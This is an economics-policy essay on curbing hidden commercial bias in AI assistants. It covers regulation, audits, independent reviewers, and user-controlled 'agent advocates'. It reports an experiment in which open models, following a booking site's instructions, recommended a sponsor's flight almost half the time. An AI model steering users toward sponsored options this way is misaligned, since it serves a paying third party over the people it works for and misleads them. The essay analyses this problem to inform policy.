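Regulation is often slow. The UK began its review of investment advice in 2006, introduced most of the rules at the end of 2012 and gave platforms until April 2016 to move existing customers to the new system. OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and the autumn of 2026. A detailed rule about where an ad may appear could be out of date before it took effect, whereas a ban on secret payments would apply to any format.

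Courts and legislatures can also remove rules. A US appeals court struck down the Department of Labor's rule for retirement advice in 2018, and Congress overturned the cap on overdraft fees before it took effect. A company deciding how to train its next model may not give up much revenue to comply with a rule it doesn't expect to last.

Regulators also make mistakes about what counts as good advice. A study for the European Commission sent 1,200 mystery shoppers to financial advisers and classed almost 60 per cent of the advice as unsuitable. Anagol and colleagues object that it counted any recommendation of shares or investment funds as too risky, although standard economic theory suggests that most people should own some shares. An official who had to define unbiased advice about mortgages or sleep could easily make a similar mistake. Public ownership doesn't guarantee good advice either.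 In India, agents for state-owned insurers were 12 percentage points less likely than agents for private companies to include term insurance in their recommendations.

A ban can also stop useful practices. The International Center for Law & Economics argues against the EU's ban on large platforms using sellers' private data to compete with them, because a platform might use that data to offer better or cheaper products. Using sellers' data is different from giving biased answers, but de Cornière and Taylor's work supports similar caution about self-favouring. An assistant that prefers its maker's free map may do little harm, or even some good. This is a reason to be more cautious about banning self-favouring than about banning secret payments from sponsors, since it is harder to see what users would gain from those payments.

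New companies may find compliance hardest. If an audit costs $1 million a year, a maker with 100 million users pays a cent per user, and a maker with 100,000 users pays $10. In 2014 the FCA found that fear of regulatory trouble was discouraging firms from offering cheap automated investment advice, though the cost of complying with the commission ban had been no higher than expected. A regulator could reduce the burden by auditing only the largest assistants at first, since these affect the most people. In the models and experiments described earlier, smaller firms had more reason to be open anyway.

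Independent reviewers could do some of this work without any law. Morningstar's ratings show that a reviewer can stay free of the bias it is meant to correct. But investors kept following the platforms' lists even though Morningstar's ratings were available throughout the period when platforms favoured funds that paid them. Gabaix and Laibson add that non-profit reviewers may be short of money and that commercial ones can have conflicts of interest. Personal finance magazines, for instance, tend to recommend frequent changes to a portfolio, which gives people a reason to buy the next issue.

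Private companies sometimes write effective rules themselves. When Apple made apps ask users for permission before tracking them, most refused, according to *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. The change protected people who would never have looked for a privacy setting. But Apple could impose the rule because it controlled the phones that other companies' apps ran on, and no company has that kind of control over all AI assistants.

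The same article argues that more competition can even make matters worse when firms earn money by acting against their users. It cites an estimate by the UK competition authority that firms earn about 70 per cent less if they give up advertising based on people's behaviour. A firm without that income has less to spend on its product, so every firm has a reason to advertise this way. The article is about privacy, but a maker of unbiased assistants would face the same pressure from rivals that earn hidden commissions.

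### Assistants that work for the user

The most ambitious market alternative is an assistant that no platform controls. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes "agent advocates", which would act only for their users and run on the user's own computer or in a private, encrypted cloud. Such an agent could compare flights across many sites, ignore advertising and switch booking services if the current one became biased. A buyer's agent could also deal directly with a seller's agent.

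An open model would not be enough to protect users from hidden commercial bias. The ten open models in Maier and colleagues' flight experiment recommended the sponsor's flight almost half the time, because the booking site had written their instructions. A user who runs her own agent can avoid this by writing the instructions herself, but she would still depend on whoever trained the model, since any bias from training remains in the model she downloads.

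Kapoor and colleagues don't expect the market to produce agent advocates on its own. Large platforms already have the users, the data and the money, and it is hard to leave an assistant that has learned your habits over several years. They therefore call for broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, for common technical standards, and for regulation that stops platforms from shutting out other companies' agents. Gabaix and Laibson considered a similar remedy for printers, in which a regulator would open the market to other companies' cartridges. An airline or shop that could block outside agents would be like a printer maker that blocks cheap ink.

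If only careful people used agent advocates, though, they could make hidden bias in assistants easier to sustain. In the adapted model, an informed user spends $2 a month on precautions. If an agent advocate took those precautions for $1, she would have more reason to stay with the subsidised, biased assistant, and hiding the bias would be profitable when just 12.5 per cent of users were naive, rather than 25 per cent. The agents would protect everyone only if they were built into phones or browsers, so that people who had never thought about bias used them too.

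### Giving rivals something to advertise

In the UK, regulation helped fund platforms compete on price by making their charges visible, without setting them. Before the ban on commissions, investors paid one fee to the fund manager, who passed part of it to the platform, so platforms were hard to compare. Once platforms had to charge customers separately, people could shop around, and the FCA's 2014 review reported a significant fall in what platforms charged customers who dealt with them directly. Providers that had never paid high commissions could also compete on more equal terms. Competition among human advisers stayed weaker, and in 2020 the FCA still thought they faced little pressure to offer cheaper services.

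Audits could help AI makers compete in a similar way if the results named each maker. A maker that paid for its own audit could advertise a good result, but makers expecting a bad one would not pay for an audit. In the earlier example of unraveling, makers had bias scores from 0 to 100, with 100 the least biased. If a quarter of users are naive and an audit costs the equivalent of 5 points, every maker below 48 chooses not to disclose its score. Compulsory audits with published scores would reveal those makers' scores too. Naive users might never read the scores, but journalists would, and a rival could cite the scores in a commercial without having to defend its own research in court.

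Published audits would help rivals most with advice like that on insomnia, where users can't protect themselves and a rival can't gather the proof alone. With flights, an audit would give informed users little reason to leave a cheap, biased assistant. The naive users who subsidize the low price for informed users would still need a rule against the commission itself to protect them.
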